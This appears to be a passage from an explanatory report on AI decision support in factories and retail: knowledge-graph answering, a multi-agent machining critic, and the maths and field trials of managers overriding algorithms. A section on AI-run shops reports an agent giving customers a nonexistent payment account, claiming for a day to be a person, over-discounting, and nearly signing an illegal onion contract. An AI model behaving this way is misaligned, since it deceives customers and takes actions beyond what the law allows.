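| Retrieved facts | M7 has 20 free hours, Ines can run it, and M4 should be back on Thursday | Ines is ill and nobody has updated the graph |
| Calculation | A program works out that M7 can make 80 housings and that the other 40 need ten hours of overtime on M4, at an extra cost of €3,100 | The program leaves out set-up time, or the language model does the sums itself and makes a mistake |
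| Wording | The language model recommends M7 plus overtime and adds that the plan depends on M4's repair | It leaves out the condition about the repair |

Suppose the model takes "Friday" to mean midnight on Friday, and M7 has eight more free hours that day. The program then calculates that M7 can make 112 housings in 28 hours, leaving only eight housings for overtime. The query is valid, the facts are true and the arithmetic is right, but M7 finishes 32 of the housings after the truck has left.

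The manager would probably notice this if the screen showed "120 housings, truck leaves Friday 8:00, no outsourcing" above the answer. A program should generate that line from the query, because the language model may describe what the manager asked instead of what the query looked for.

### Answers from the steel literature

*Traceable Knowledge Graph Reasoning Enables LLM-Assisted Decision Support for Industrial VOCs* (Su, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions in a similar way. It covers volatile organic compounds (VOCs), a group of air pollutants, and how steel plants can control them. A language model extracted the knowledge graph from 382 scientific papers. When a user asks a question, the system writes a Cypher query and follows links from the matching items to the passages that mention them. A language model then writes an answer from this material. If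 the graph contains too little information, the system searches the passages directly and, as a last resort, Wikipedia.

In the first version of the graph, 57 percent of the items had no link to any other. Su and colleagues reduced this to about 4 percent, mainly by merging duplicates and adding the text passages as items. But 54,255 of the 81,779 links in the finished graph record only that a passage mentions an item. A user can follow such a link to the source, but cannot tell from it whether a process emits a pollutant or is only mentioned in the same paragraph.

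Four experts each rated the answers to 100 questions. Of the 400 ratings, 284 were for fully correct answers, 107 for partly correct ones and 9 for severe errors. Su and colleagues report a precision of 96.93 percent, but their formula leaves out the partly correct answers. When these are included, fully correct answers account for 71 percent of the ratings. The experts seem to have found it hard to agree on severe errors. Two of them reported none, so at least two experts disagreed with every severe-error rating.

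The published examples also suggest that the answer depends on how a user phrases the question. For a general question about sintering, the process that bakes fine iron ore into lumps, the system gave an emission factor of 11.14 grams of non-methane hydrocarbons per tonne. For a question about the average emission factor for sintering, its output stated that the retrieved text did not contain a complete figure. An average may need more than one value, but a user who asked only for the average would not have learnt of the 11.14-gram figure.

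Units need checking as well as numbers. The paper gives the retrieved value for chloromethane as 0.9973 milligrams per cubic metre in one place and 0.9973 grams per tonne in another. The first is a concentration in a gas and the second an amount per tonne of material. A program that compared only the digits in an answer and its source would accept either unit.

The paper also compares the system with general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and concludes that their answers are generic or wrong. But it shows their answers to only one question, and experts rated only the new system. The comparison is weak evidence that a graph was necessary, and we can infer very little from it about the general models of late 2026.

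### Calculating corrections for a milling machine

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for machining that splits the work among four language-model agents, each with a limited job. One interprets the request and passes it on. A second does the analysis, but may report only numbers that ordinary programs have calculated. A third retrieves knowledge from a graph. The fourth, the critic, checks that every number comes from a program's output, that every rule comes from a statement in the graph, and that proposed corrections stay within safe limits. The critic can accept an answer, send it back or refer it to a person, and must refer it after a set number of failed attempts.

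The team made 16 titanium rotor blades and measured how far each one deviated from the design at 15 pairs of points. The programs predict the deviation at a given pair on blade number *n* as

*p* + *c* + *b*(*n* − 1)

Here *p* is the error that a simulation of the machine's movements predicts, *c* is a constant error that the simulation does not explain, and *b* is the change from one blade to the next, which the team uses as a rough measure of tool wear. Because the tool tilts by 25 degrees, a correction of Δ changes the tool's length setting by Δ cos 25° and its radius setting by Δ sin 25°. For the first pair of points, the system gives 0.002497 and 0.001164 inches, which fit these formulas when Δ is about 0.00276 inches.

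A sentence can be wrong even when its numbers are correct. In the same example, the engineer asked for corrections for "parts 4 to 16", meaning blades. The answer labels the values as corrections for "inspection pairs 4–16", which are places on a blade, and then lists all 15 pairs. A critic that only traces each number to its source would miss this error.

Hoang and colleagues compared the system with a single language model that had the same tools, using 75 questions and six small open models from 2025. When a question needed only one tool, the better single models did as well as the system. Splitting up the work raised the success rate by up to 87.5 percentage points when a question needed two tools in sequence, and by at least 32 points when it needed three or more. The 87.5 figure is puzzling, because with 25 questions per level, differences should be multiples of four points.

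In another test, about 30 percent of the hints about which tools a question needed were deliberately removed. The average F1 score, which falls when the system misses necessary tools or calls unnecessary ones, was 0.29 out of 1 without the critic and 0.67 with it. The critic recovered every missing tool in 61 percent of the affected trials.

The graph helped less, raising the share of correct multiple-choice answers from 47 to 57 percent, even though the questions came from the titanium-machining papers used to build it. In simulation, the corrections reduced the predicted deviation from around 0.01 inches to about 0.001 inches over most of the blade, but the team did not machine a blade with them.

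### Accurate answers and better decisions

All of these tests measured output, such as matching terms, completed forms, expert ratings and tool calls. None measured whether engineers or managers made better decisions with the system, although a study of explanations for a screw-placing robot, discussed later, did involve users. A correct answer does not change a manager's decision if she already knew it. An error does no harm if she catches it by opening the source, but she has little reason to open it when the answer is fluently worded.

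A company could test this by giving its planners records of past breakdowns, half with the plain list of strategies and half with the language model added, and comparing the cost and lateness of the plans they choose. It should also run each question several times, because a single run would not show whether the recommendation for the same breakdown changes, for example from M7 to the contract shop.

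### Agents that run a business

Trials in which a language model runs a business mostly measure the results of the system's own decisions. In early 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a startup that had already tested models in a simulated vending machine business called Vending-Bench. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

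The shop lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After a customer questioned its discounts, it announced it would end them, then brought them back within days. For about a day it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

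Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, in which most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still could not pay, so a person checked every purchase. Anthropic considers compulsory procedures such as this research one of the most effective changes, but the model, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

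Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Both agents were ready to agree a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The critic in the machining system has an advantage over the second agent because it checks answers against program outputs and fixed limits as well as using its own judgement.

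Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a San Francisco boutique managed by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a $100,000 budget. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the agent made nearly all the decisions about stock, design and hiring, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that it also set the prices. Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs's businesses as having no human decision-makers, but people signed the lease, helped with permits and remained the employees' legal employer.

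In August, the agent decided to fire an employee (Barmann, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, 2026). By September, the store had no customers and was losing money fast, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Slashdot's summary of an SFGATE article. A new boutique under a human manager might also have lost money in its first five months, and there was no such shop to compare it with. The founders told Observer, for *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), that they wanted to find out what the agent could and could not handle, so profit was not the main aim.

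In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent based on Google's Gemini. Reports on how it was doing differed sharply. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) described the agent as driving the café out of business, and three days later PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Landymore cites sales of $5,700 against spending of more than $16,000, though Andon Labs hoped that the gap mostly reflected one-off set-up costs.

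The agent's orders are more revealing than the early accounts. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and too much bread arrived on some days and none on others. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

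A knowledge graph of the café's equipment, menu and past orders could have stopped several of these purchases. A rule that every ingredient must belong to a dish the café can prepare would reject the eggs and the canned tomatoes, and a stored record of orders would remain available after they had left the context window. Such rules would not have stopped the onion contract unless somebody had thought to model the 1958 law, and they would not have helped the boutique's agent work out how many candles its customers wanted.

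## Testing whether managers' overrides improve decisions

A company can test whether a manager's overrides help by comparing how many bad recommendations she corrects with how many good ones she makes worse.

### The break-even catch rate

Suppose the system is right with probability *a*. The keep rate, *k*, is the share of its correct recommendations after which the final decision is also correct. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of its wrong recommendations that the manager corrects. She and the system together are then right with probability

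*a*·*k* + (1 − *a*)·*c*

The system alone is right with probability *a*, which equals *a*·*k* + *a*·(1 − *k*). Both expressions contain *a*·*k*, so the manager improves on the system only if

(1 − *a*)·*c* > *a*·(1 − *k*)

The left side is the share of all decisions that she corrects, and the right side is the share that she changes from right to wrong. The break-even catch rate is therefore *a*·(1 − *k*)/(1 − *a*).

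Suppose the system in the pump plant makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 of them are right (*a* = 0.90). The manager keeps 97 percent of the right ones (*k* = 0.97), so she keeps 873 and wrongly overrides 27. To make up for this, she has to correct 27 of the 100 wrong ones, a catch rate of 0.27. If she corrects only 20 (*c* = 0.20), 893 of the final decisions are right, seven fewer than if the plant had followed the system every time.

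A keep rate of 97 percent sounds careful, but right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones here. Losing one percentage point of keep rate costs as many good decisions as nine points of catch rate would bring in. The break-even point rises steeply as the system gets better:

| Share of recommendations that are right (*a*) | Break-even catch rate when *k* = 0.97 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.07 |
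| 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0.98 | 1.47 (impossible) |

Once the system is right more than about 97.1 percent of the time, a manager with this keep rate cannot improve on it even if she catches every error. Improving the model can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if she works exactly as before. If she rarely sees an error, she may also stop looking for one, which would lower her catch rate and raise her keep rate.

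A correction counts only if the final decision is right. If the manager rejects M7 because its spindle is in pieces but sends the housings to a shop that cannot hold the tolerance, she has noticed the error, but her override does not count as a correction. The company also has to define "right" before it looks at the results, for example as any plan that meets the deadline and costs at most 5 percent more than the cheapest workable one.

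Comparing the manager's decisions with those of the system alone matters only where the company could let the system decide. If she would be right 70 percent of the time without the system, 89.3 percent with it is a large improvement. Where a law or contract requires a person to decide, her results with and without the system may be the only comparison worth making. A plant that is free to automate the decision would make seven more good decisions in every thousand by doing so.

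### The cost of each error and of the review

Counting right and wrong decisions treats all errors as equally bad. Let *V* be the average loss that the manager avoids by correcting a wrong recommendation, *S* the average loss when she spoils a right one, and *R* the cost of reviewing one recommendation. Her review then pays for itself if

(1 − *a*)·*c*·*V* > *a*·(1 − *k*)·*S* + *R*

In the pump plant, a wrong recommendation might lead to a late delivery and a €4,000 penalty, while an unnecessary override might cost €500 in overtime. Each review takes five minutes of the manager's time, or about €5. At the same rates as before, over 1,000 recommendations she corrects 20 errors, which saves €80,000, and spoils 27 good plans, which costs €13,500. The reviews cost another €5,000. The plant is €61,500 better off, although it makes seven fewer right decisions. The share of errors she must catch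 to break even falls from 27 percent to just under 5 percent.

If both kinds of error cost €500, the same manager's overrides save €10,000 but cost €18,500. The plant would then do better to let the system decide, or to ask her to review only the decisions where a mistake is expensive.

Many management decisions are better or worse by degree, as when one schedule is somewhat cheaper than another. For these, the company can estimate how much profit the overrides added or lost on average, instead of using the rates. This estimate needs only the overridden cases, since an accepted recommendation leads to the same result with or without the manager.

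### What to log and what to randomise

For each decision, the company needs to log the recommendation, the final decision and the outcome. In a random sample of cases, it is sensible to also ask the manager what she would do before she sees the recommendation. Her answers show how well she would do alone and let the company count negative consultations, in which the recommendation leads her to change a right decision to a wrong one. Asking every time would take longer and might make her more attached to her own plans.

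The effect of an override is difficult to measure because the log cannot show what the rejected plan would have cost. Comparing overridden decisions with accepted ones does not solve this, because managers may override mostly in difficult cases. Orders with overrides could then be late more often than the rest even if every override reduced the delay.

A company can test whether managers' overrides improve decisions by randomising which ones take effect. The manager enters her overrides as usual, and a program carries out a randomly chosen half of them and follows the original recommendation for the rest. Because the two groups are assigned at random, the difference in their average cost estimates the overrides' effect on cost.

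A plant would have to exempt some overrides from the trial. It cannot run the housings on a dismantled machine, and it should not block an override made for safety. It has to write down these exceptions in advance. Because they include some of the most useful overrides, the trial underestimates the value of overriding. Overrides can also affect one another. If the program blocks one and the order takes up M7's free hours, other orders lose those hours. Randomising whole weeks or production lines avoids most of this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

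The small number of overrides is also a problem. In the example above, the manager repaired 20 decisions and spoiled 27. Even if the plant knew for certain what each override did, it couldn't rule out chance, because 47 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly nearly 40% of the time. A plant with a few breakdowns a week would need years of data. It could instead replay past breakdowns for which engineers have since worked out the best plan, or estimate the catch rate by planting known errors among the recommendations.

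Amazon faces the measurement problem with software that assigns warehouse staff to different areas. According to an internal document quoted in HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, the company cannot meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless it controls whether managers follow it. Amazon's documents set a goal of much stricter enforcement in 2026. Managers object that the software withdraws staff after dips in volume that may reverse within minutes, and that it ignores differences in workers' abilities. Amazon says that it is testing the technology at a few US sites and that managers still make the final staffing decisions.

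Amazon's document makes a reasonable point, since a recommendation that nobody follows has no outcome to measure. But enforcing every recommendation would leave no managers' decisions to compare with the software's. Enforcing a randomly chosen half would show how well the software does and whether the managers' objections are justified.

### Experiments that blocked overrides

Researchers have run such experiments at a few companies. None of the systems in these studies is known to be semantic, and several manage stock or set prices for retailers. The effects may differ in size in a factory, but the same method applies there.

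*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a US retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software recommends underperforming products for removal from stores, but the buyers who stock the stores rejected more than half of these recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the retailer then honoured the overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

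Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. They raised it by more than 23 percent for products in the growth stage, which were new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the gain to the buyers' private information. A new part has no sales history from which software could forecast demand. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealership, so the manufacturers who supply the dealerships learn early which parts fail. Interviews confirmed that the buyers talk to those manufacturers all the time. The trial did not vary who talked to whom, so it does not prove that the conversations caused the gain. Still, the retailer would probably earn more by honouring overrides only for growth-stage products than under either policy in the trial.

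Pricing at the online fashion retailer Zalando offers a way to tell good overrides from bad ones without relying on product age. An algorithm sets a discount of up to 70 percent for each product in each country, usually once a week. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range, can override it, but only to lower the price, and they choose the same discount for every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that prices set this way accounted for about 15 percent of revenue and 7 percent of profits.

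Before its experiments, Zalando used its own forecasts to predict the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's, and ranked the overrides by the difference. The first experiment covered only the worse half of this ranking, about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides for a random group of these products without telling the category managers. Prices in that group rose by 30 percent, revenue fell by 60 percent, and profit rose by 237 percent. The profit increase looks larger than it is because profit with the overrides was probably close to zero. In one half of the sample, these products would have made a loss.

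The second experiment lasted 13 days and blocked all overrides, regardless of predicted quality, for a random group drawn from 650,000 products. Among the products that managers had tried to discount, blocking raised prices by about 14 percent and cut revenue by 38 percent, with no significant effect on profit overall. The effect on profit differed greatly by the overrides' predicted quality. Blocking those in the better half of the ranking reduced profit, while blocking those in the worse half seemed to raise it, though the increase was not statistically significant.

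Huelden and colleagues attribute the bad overrides partly to managers choosing one discount for countries with different demand. They think the good overrides helped because the algorithm's limits prevent sudden price changes, and an expert who has seen a trend turn can go beyond those limits.

Both experiments were short for a business that has to clear its stock by the end of the season. If Zalando keeps the price of a coat high in October and doesn't sell it, it may have to offer a larger discount in January, and a two-week trial would include the higher margin but not the later loss. The results may therefore overstate the benefit of blocking discounts. Three of the paper's four authors also worked for Zalando, though the second experiment did not straightforwardly support the company's algorithm.

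A plant could use the same kind of ranking without blocking anything. When the manager changes a schedule, the system calculates the cost of her version and asks for a reason if that cost is much higher. She may answer that the customer will accept Monday, which the calculation did not include.

### Why managers override

Different reasons for an override call for different remedies. The field studies give evidence on four reasons: private information, goals that the system omits, incentives and habit.

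Private information explains the buyers' success with new car parts. The accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole found signs of such information in another study of a car-parts retailer, summarised in their FM magazine article *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. Managers' odds of overriding the software were 10 percent higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71 percent higher for parts with volatile demand. The researchers report that managers improved stocking decisions in these situations. The difference in behaviour was small, however, since 10 percent higher odds would raise the average override rate only from 48 percent to about 50 percent.

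Their totals also allow a rough estimate of the keep and catch rates. Managers overrode the software in 48 percent of decisions. Overriding was probably wrong in 38 percent of all decisions and right in about 10 percent. In about another 10 percent, managers failed to override when they should have. The software was therefore right in about 81 percent of decisions, and managers kept its correct output in only 43 percent, a keep rate of 0.53 (43/81). They caught about half of its errors, a catch rate of about 0.5.

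On these figures, managers and software together were right 53 percent of the time. Even if the managers had caught every error the software made, they would not have made up for the good decisions they spoiled. But nobody can observe how well a part would have sold in a store that did not stock it, so classifying overrides as right or wrong involves some guesswork. The article emphasises the value of managers' judgement for new and volatile products, and overrides could help there even if they do poorly on average.

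A good override can look like a mistake if it serves a goal that the system omits. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets. The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. The automatic ordering system did not account for the work of handling deliveries or the extra sales from having goods in stock, and the regressions suggest that the managers improved on its advice by considering both. An evaluation that measured only inventory costs would have missed this benefit. Similarly, a manager at the pump plant who rejects overtime because the crew has worked two weekends in a row would appear to have wasted money if the plant judged her only by the cost of that week's schedule.

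Incentives can have the opposite effect. The retailer that Choi and her co-authors studied supplies both its own stores and independent ones. Managers were no more likely to override the software for the independent stores, but more of those overrides were downward, meaning that the manager chose not to stock a product that the software recommended. Downward overrides made up 37 percent of the total for independent stores and 7 percent for company stores. Managers reported that the independent owners were more careful with cash and regarded the software as a way to sell them more parts. According to FM magazine, the managers tended to give in, and the stores often went without products that would probably have sold.

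The owners may still have been right about their own interests. An owner short of cash may have good reason not to tie it up in slow-moving parts, even if the retailer would like him to. A more accurate forecast would do little to change that incentive, but the retailer could change it by selling on consignment, so that the owner pays for a part only after a customer has bought it.

Habit is the best-supported explanation for managers' overrides at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. In 2008, Zara tested in two countries a system that recommends clearance prices, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8 percent. After Zara introduced the system more widely, managers often ignored its recommendations. In the winter 2010 clearance sale, managers followed 61.0 percent of them in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 percent in franchise countries. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de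 Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined records of these decisions to find the reasons.

Before Zara introduced the system, managers cut a price when the remaining stock would last beyond the end of the sale. They also cut prices to merge groups of products, which left fewer prices to set. The new system was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Its median recommended price cut was zero, while the median cut that managers chose was 19.9 percent. In countries with company-owned stores, the probability of an override rose by 0.91 percentage points for each additional week that the stock would last and by 2.64 points for each additional product group to price. In franchise countries, each additional product group lowered the probability by 1.5 points. Managers earned more when revenue was higher, so pay does not explain the pattern.

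Zara tried to get managers to follow its recommendations more often by changing the information it showed them. In 2011, it began to show managers how much revenue they had earned relative to the initial value of their stock. This had no measurable effect on how often they followed the recommendations. A year later, it added each manager's own figure from the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of company-owned stores. The share rose most, by 15.3 points, among managers who had followed the fewest recommendations, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed the most. Some of this convergence would probably have happened anyway, because people with unusually high or low values in one period tend to move towards the average in the next.

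Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the study is weaker than a randomised trial. It also mainly measures whether managers followed advice. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that revenue was lower where managers deviated from the advice more often, and that the revenue measure improved between 2010 and 2013. But in countries where clothes sell badly, revenue may be lower and managers may have more reason to cut prices. The pilot is better evidence that following the system was worthwhile.

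Habit is most harmful if managers trust their own judgement most where it adds least. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field study of automatic ordering, found that store managers complied least when the algorithm was most precise. They postponed orders it recommended, placed orders it did not, and increased quantities. They followed it more closely when demand was hard to forecast and their own judgement was most valuable. In terms of the formula, the keep rate was lowest where *a* was highest and the break-even catch rate was already hard to reach. This pattern is not universal, since managers at the car-parts retailer overrode slightly more often for products that were hard to forecast.

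A short list of reasons on the override screen helps to tell these cases apart, as long as the company checks the answers against the results. The check is needed because managers who override from habit will seldom give that as their reason.

### Building managers' knowledge into the system

If managers keep overriding for the same good reason, the company can build that reason into the system. Van Donselaar and colleagues did this with the supermarket orders, using managers' past changes to estimate how orders should move between days and adjusting the automatic advice to match. Their method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with similar average stock. Its advantage over manual overrides is presumably consistency, because a manager ordering thousands of items will not adjust each with equal care.

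*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines overrides by warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba, where software tells them which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and this increased packing time. Sometimes they knew a better solution. At other times the prescribed arrangement was too intricate for them, or they preferred not to follow it.

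The team trained a program to predict when workers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. It then randomly assigned orders to the new or the old software. Among the packages the program flagged, the new software reduced the share that workers switched to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and cut average packing time by 4.5 percent. Workers in both groups could still depart from the instructions, so the improvement came from better instructions rather than stricter enforcement.

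This approach can improve results even when the person is not strictly right. A perfectly packed small box is no use if the worker gives up halfway and repacks everything. Similarly, a production schedule with six changeovers in one shift may be optimal on paper but take longer than one with three, because the crew cannot carry it out at the assumed speed.

Using managers' own forecasts as an input may also make them more willing to accept the result. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) describes a field experiment at a vending machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which drinks to stock. Workers were reluctant to follow it on average, but became more willing once it took their sales forecasts into account. The change helped less when sales were volatile, when workers already followed the algorithm more. Greater willingness is only useful if the advice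 is good, and including a bad forecast could make the advice worse.

Salespeople's habits can also be worth copying. Huelden and colleagues cite a field experiment by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer in which an algorithm learned to imitate salespeople from their past prices. Its recommendations raised profits, probably because it applied the salespeople's usual policy without the lapses that occur when they are busy.

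No study here compares a veto with built-in knowledge in an otherwise identical trial. In the successful cases, though, the same knowledge applied to many decisions and left a pattern in the data. The supermarket managers' concern about busy days, for example, came up every week. A veto is more useful for one-off information, such as a customer saying on the telephone that Monday would be fine, because a program trained on past overrides would not predict it.

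Semantic systems have a practical advantage here, because the company can often enter what a manager knows without retraining anything. If she rejects M7 because its spindle is in pieces, her override corrects only that schedule, and the system may recommend M7 for another order an hour later. If she instead records that M7 is out of service, the reasoner excludes it from every plan until someone changes the entry. Likewise, a rule limiting consecutive weekends of overtime would spare her from rejecting the same kind of plan each month. Only the customer's remark needs more work, because the ontology must first allow an order to have a negotiable due date.

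George Mason University mentions another way to combine buyers' judgment with the algorithm at the car-parts retailer. Buyers would choose which products to carry, using what they hear from suppliers, and the algorithm would distribute the products among the stores. Each buyer would make far fewer decisions, and none would require comparing thousands of combinations of part and location. This arrangement was still a proposal, though the retailer and the researchers were planning further experiments on joint decisions.

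### The meta-analysis of human-AI combinations

Results from a broader set of laboratory and field experiments are consistent with those from the trials at retailers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together, and the experiments provided 370 comparisons in total.

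Vaccaro and colleagues combined results measured in different units by using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. They did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In over 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

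Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this, since both used the same interface and an AI that was 73 percent accurate. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. That is four percentage points below the AI alone, so people must have spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. That is 17 points above the AI alone, which was wrong on 27 percent of the pictures, so people must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors.

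Car parts fit the same pattern. Buyers' overrides improved decisions about new parts, because the buyers had more information about them than the software did. For mature parts, the software had years of sales data to draw on, and overrides mostly made decisions worse.

However, the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular plant, because nearly all of the variation between the results (97.7 percent) came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance in sampling people. About 85 percent of the comparisons were decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. These showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks in which people created something, such as a text or image, showed a gain of 0.19 that was not significantly different from zero. Choosing a strategy from a semantic system's list is a decision task, though adding a new strategy to the list is closer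 to creation.

Many of the participants were also students or online workers, who are unlikely to have known anything about a case that the AI did not. A production manager who walks past M7 every morning can know things about it that the AI does not, an advantage these experiments leave out. That should raise her catch rate, but in the field trials the benefit of managers' private information did not always outweigh the harm from overriding good recommendations.

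Later work both supports and qualifies the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they considered only the experiments from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argues that its pessimistic conclusion comes from experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. If that is right, a company should use the log of recommendations and outcomes to show managers how their overrides turned out.

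The most recent evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that a program updates as new studies appear. It covers newer experiments, almost none of which Vaccaro and colleagues had included. Again, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did not beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Stronger AI systems have evidently not removed the problem, and they might make it worse, because under the break-even formula a higher *a* requires a higher catch rate.

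In both analyses, dividing the work looks more promising than having the person check a finished answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start, and the average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With more studies available, *AutoAnalysis* links some division of labour to better results, both against people alone (*p* = 0.005) and against the better of the two (*p* = 0.031). Researchers did not assign the division at random across these studies, so the tasks that were easy to divide may have differed in other ways. In the pump plant, the manager might tell the system which machines are really available and which customers can wait, then let it calculate the schedule.

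## Choosing which steps to automate

A designer can automate each of the four stages of a decision to a different level. Suppose the mechanic used the pump plant's last spare spindle to repair M4. A new one costs €9,000 and takes six weeks to arrive. M7 and M9 need the same model, so if either machine's spindle fails before a new one arrives, that machine will stand idle until it does. The manager has to decide whether to order a new spindle now.

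| Stage | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The system shows the stock count when she asks for it. She phones the supplier about delivery times and asks the mechanic how M7 and M9 sound. | The system collects stock counts, vibration readings and delivery times, and shows only the parts that need attention. She sees the readings behind an entry if she opens it. |
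| Information analysis | The system plots M7's vibration over the past year. She judges how long the spindle will last. | The system calculates a 12 percent chance that a spindle will fail within six weeks. She sees the figure and can question its assumptions. |
| Decision and action selection | The system lists every feasible strategy, such as buying a new spindle or reconditioning the old one. She picks one. | The system picks the new spindle. She can reject it, but does not see the alternatives. |
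| Action implementation | The system fills in the order form. She checks it and sends it. | The system sends the order and notifies her. She can cancel it if the supplier allows that. |

Different stages can be automated to different levels. The system could calculate the risk entirely by itself and leave the choice to the manager. Simple stock software does hardly any analysis but automatically orders a part as soon as the count falls below a fixed number. Neither design is clearly more automated, because nobody has a scale for weighing automation at a later stage against a higher level of automation.

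A high level of automation at the first stage can hide mistakes from the manager, even though she still makes the decision. If the system treats an odd vibration reading from M9 as a sensor fault and leaves M9 off the list, she has no reason to open the reading and correct the mistake.

### The lumberjack effect

Researchers who study automation often expect a trade-off. More automation should improve results and reduce workload while it works, but people who relied on more of it should do worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The proposed reason is that people lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next.

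Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base their case for the trade-off on a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control and flying. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis instead ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people did. It counted two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

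It then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. A tau of +1 means that performance, workload or awareness rose with every step of automation, −1 means that it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent relation. The table shows the averages across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published *p* (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
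| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the evidence for the other three results is weaker. The tests were one-tailed, so they considered only effects in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would double the *p*-values, to about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness. The workload figure also seems to be wrong, because the published *t*-value of −1.28 for 12 experiments gives a one-tailed *p* of about 0.11. Tau measures only how consistently an outcome changes with automation, so it can't show how much time people lost when the system failed.

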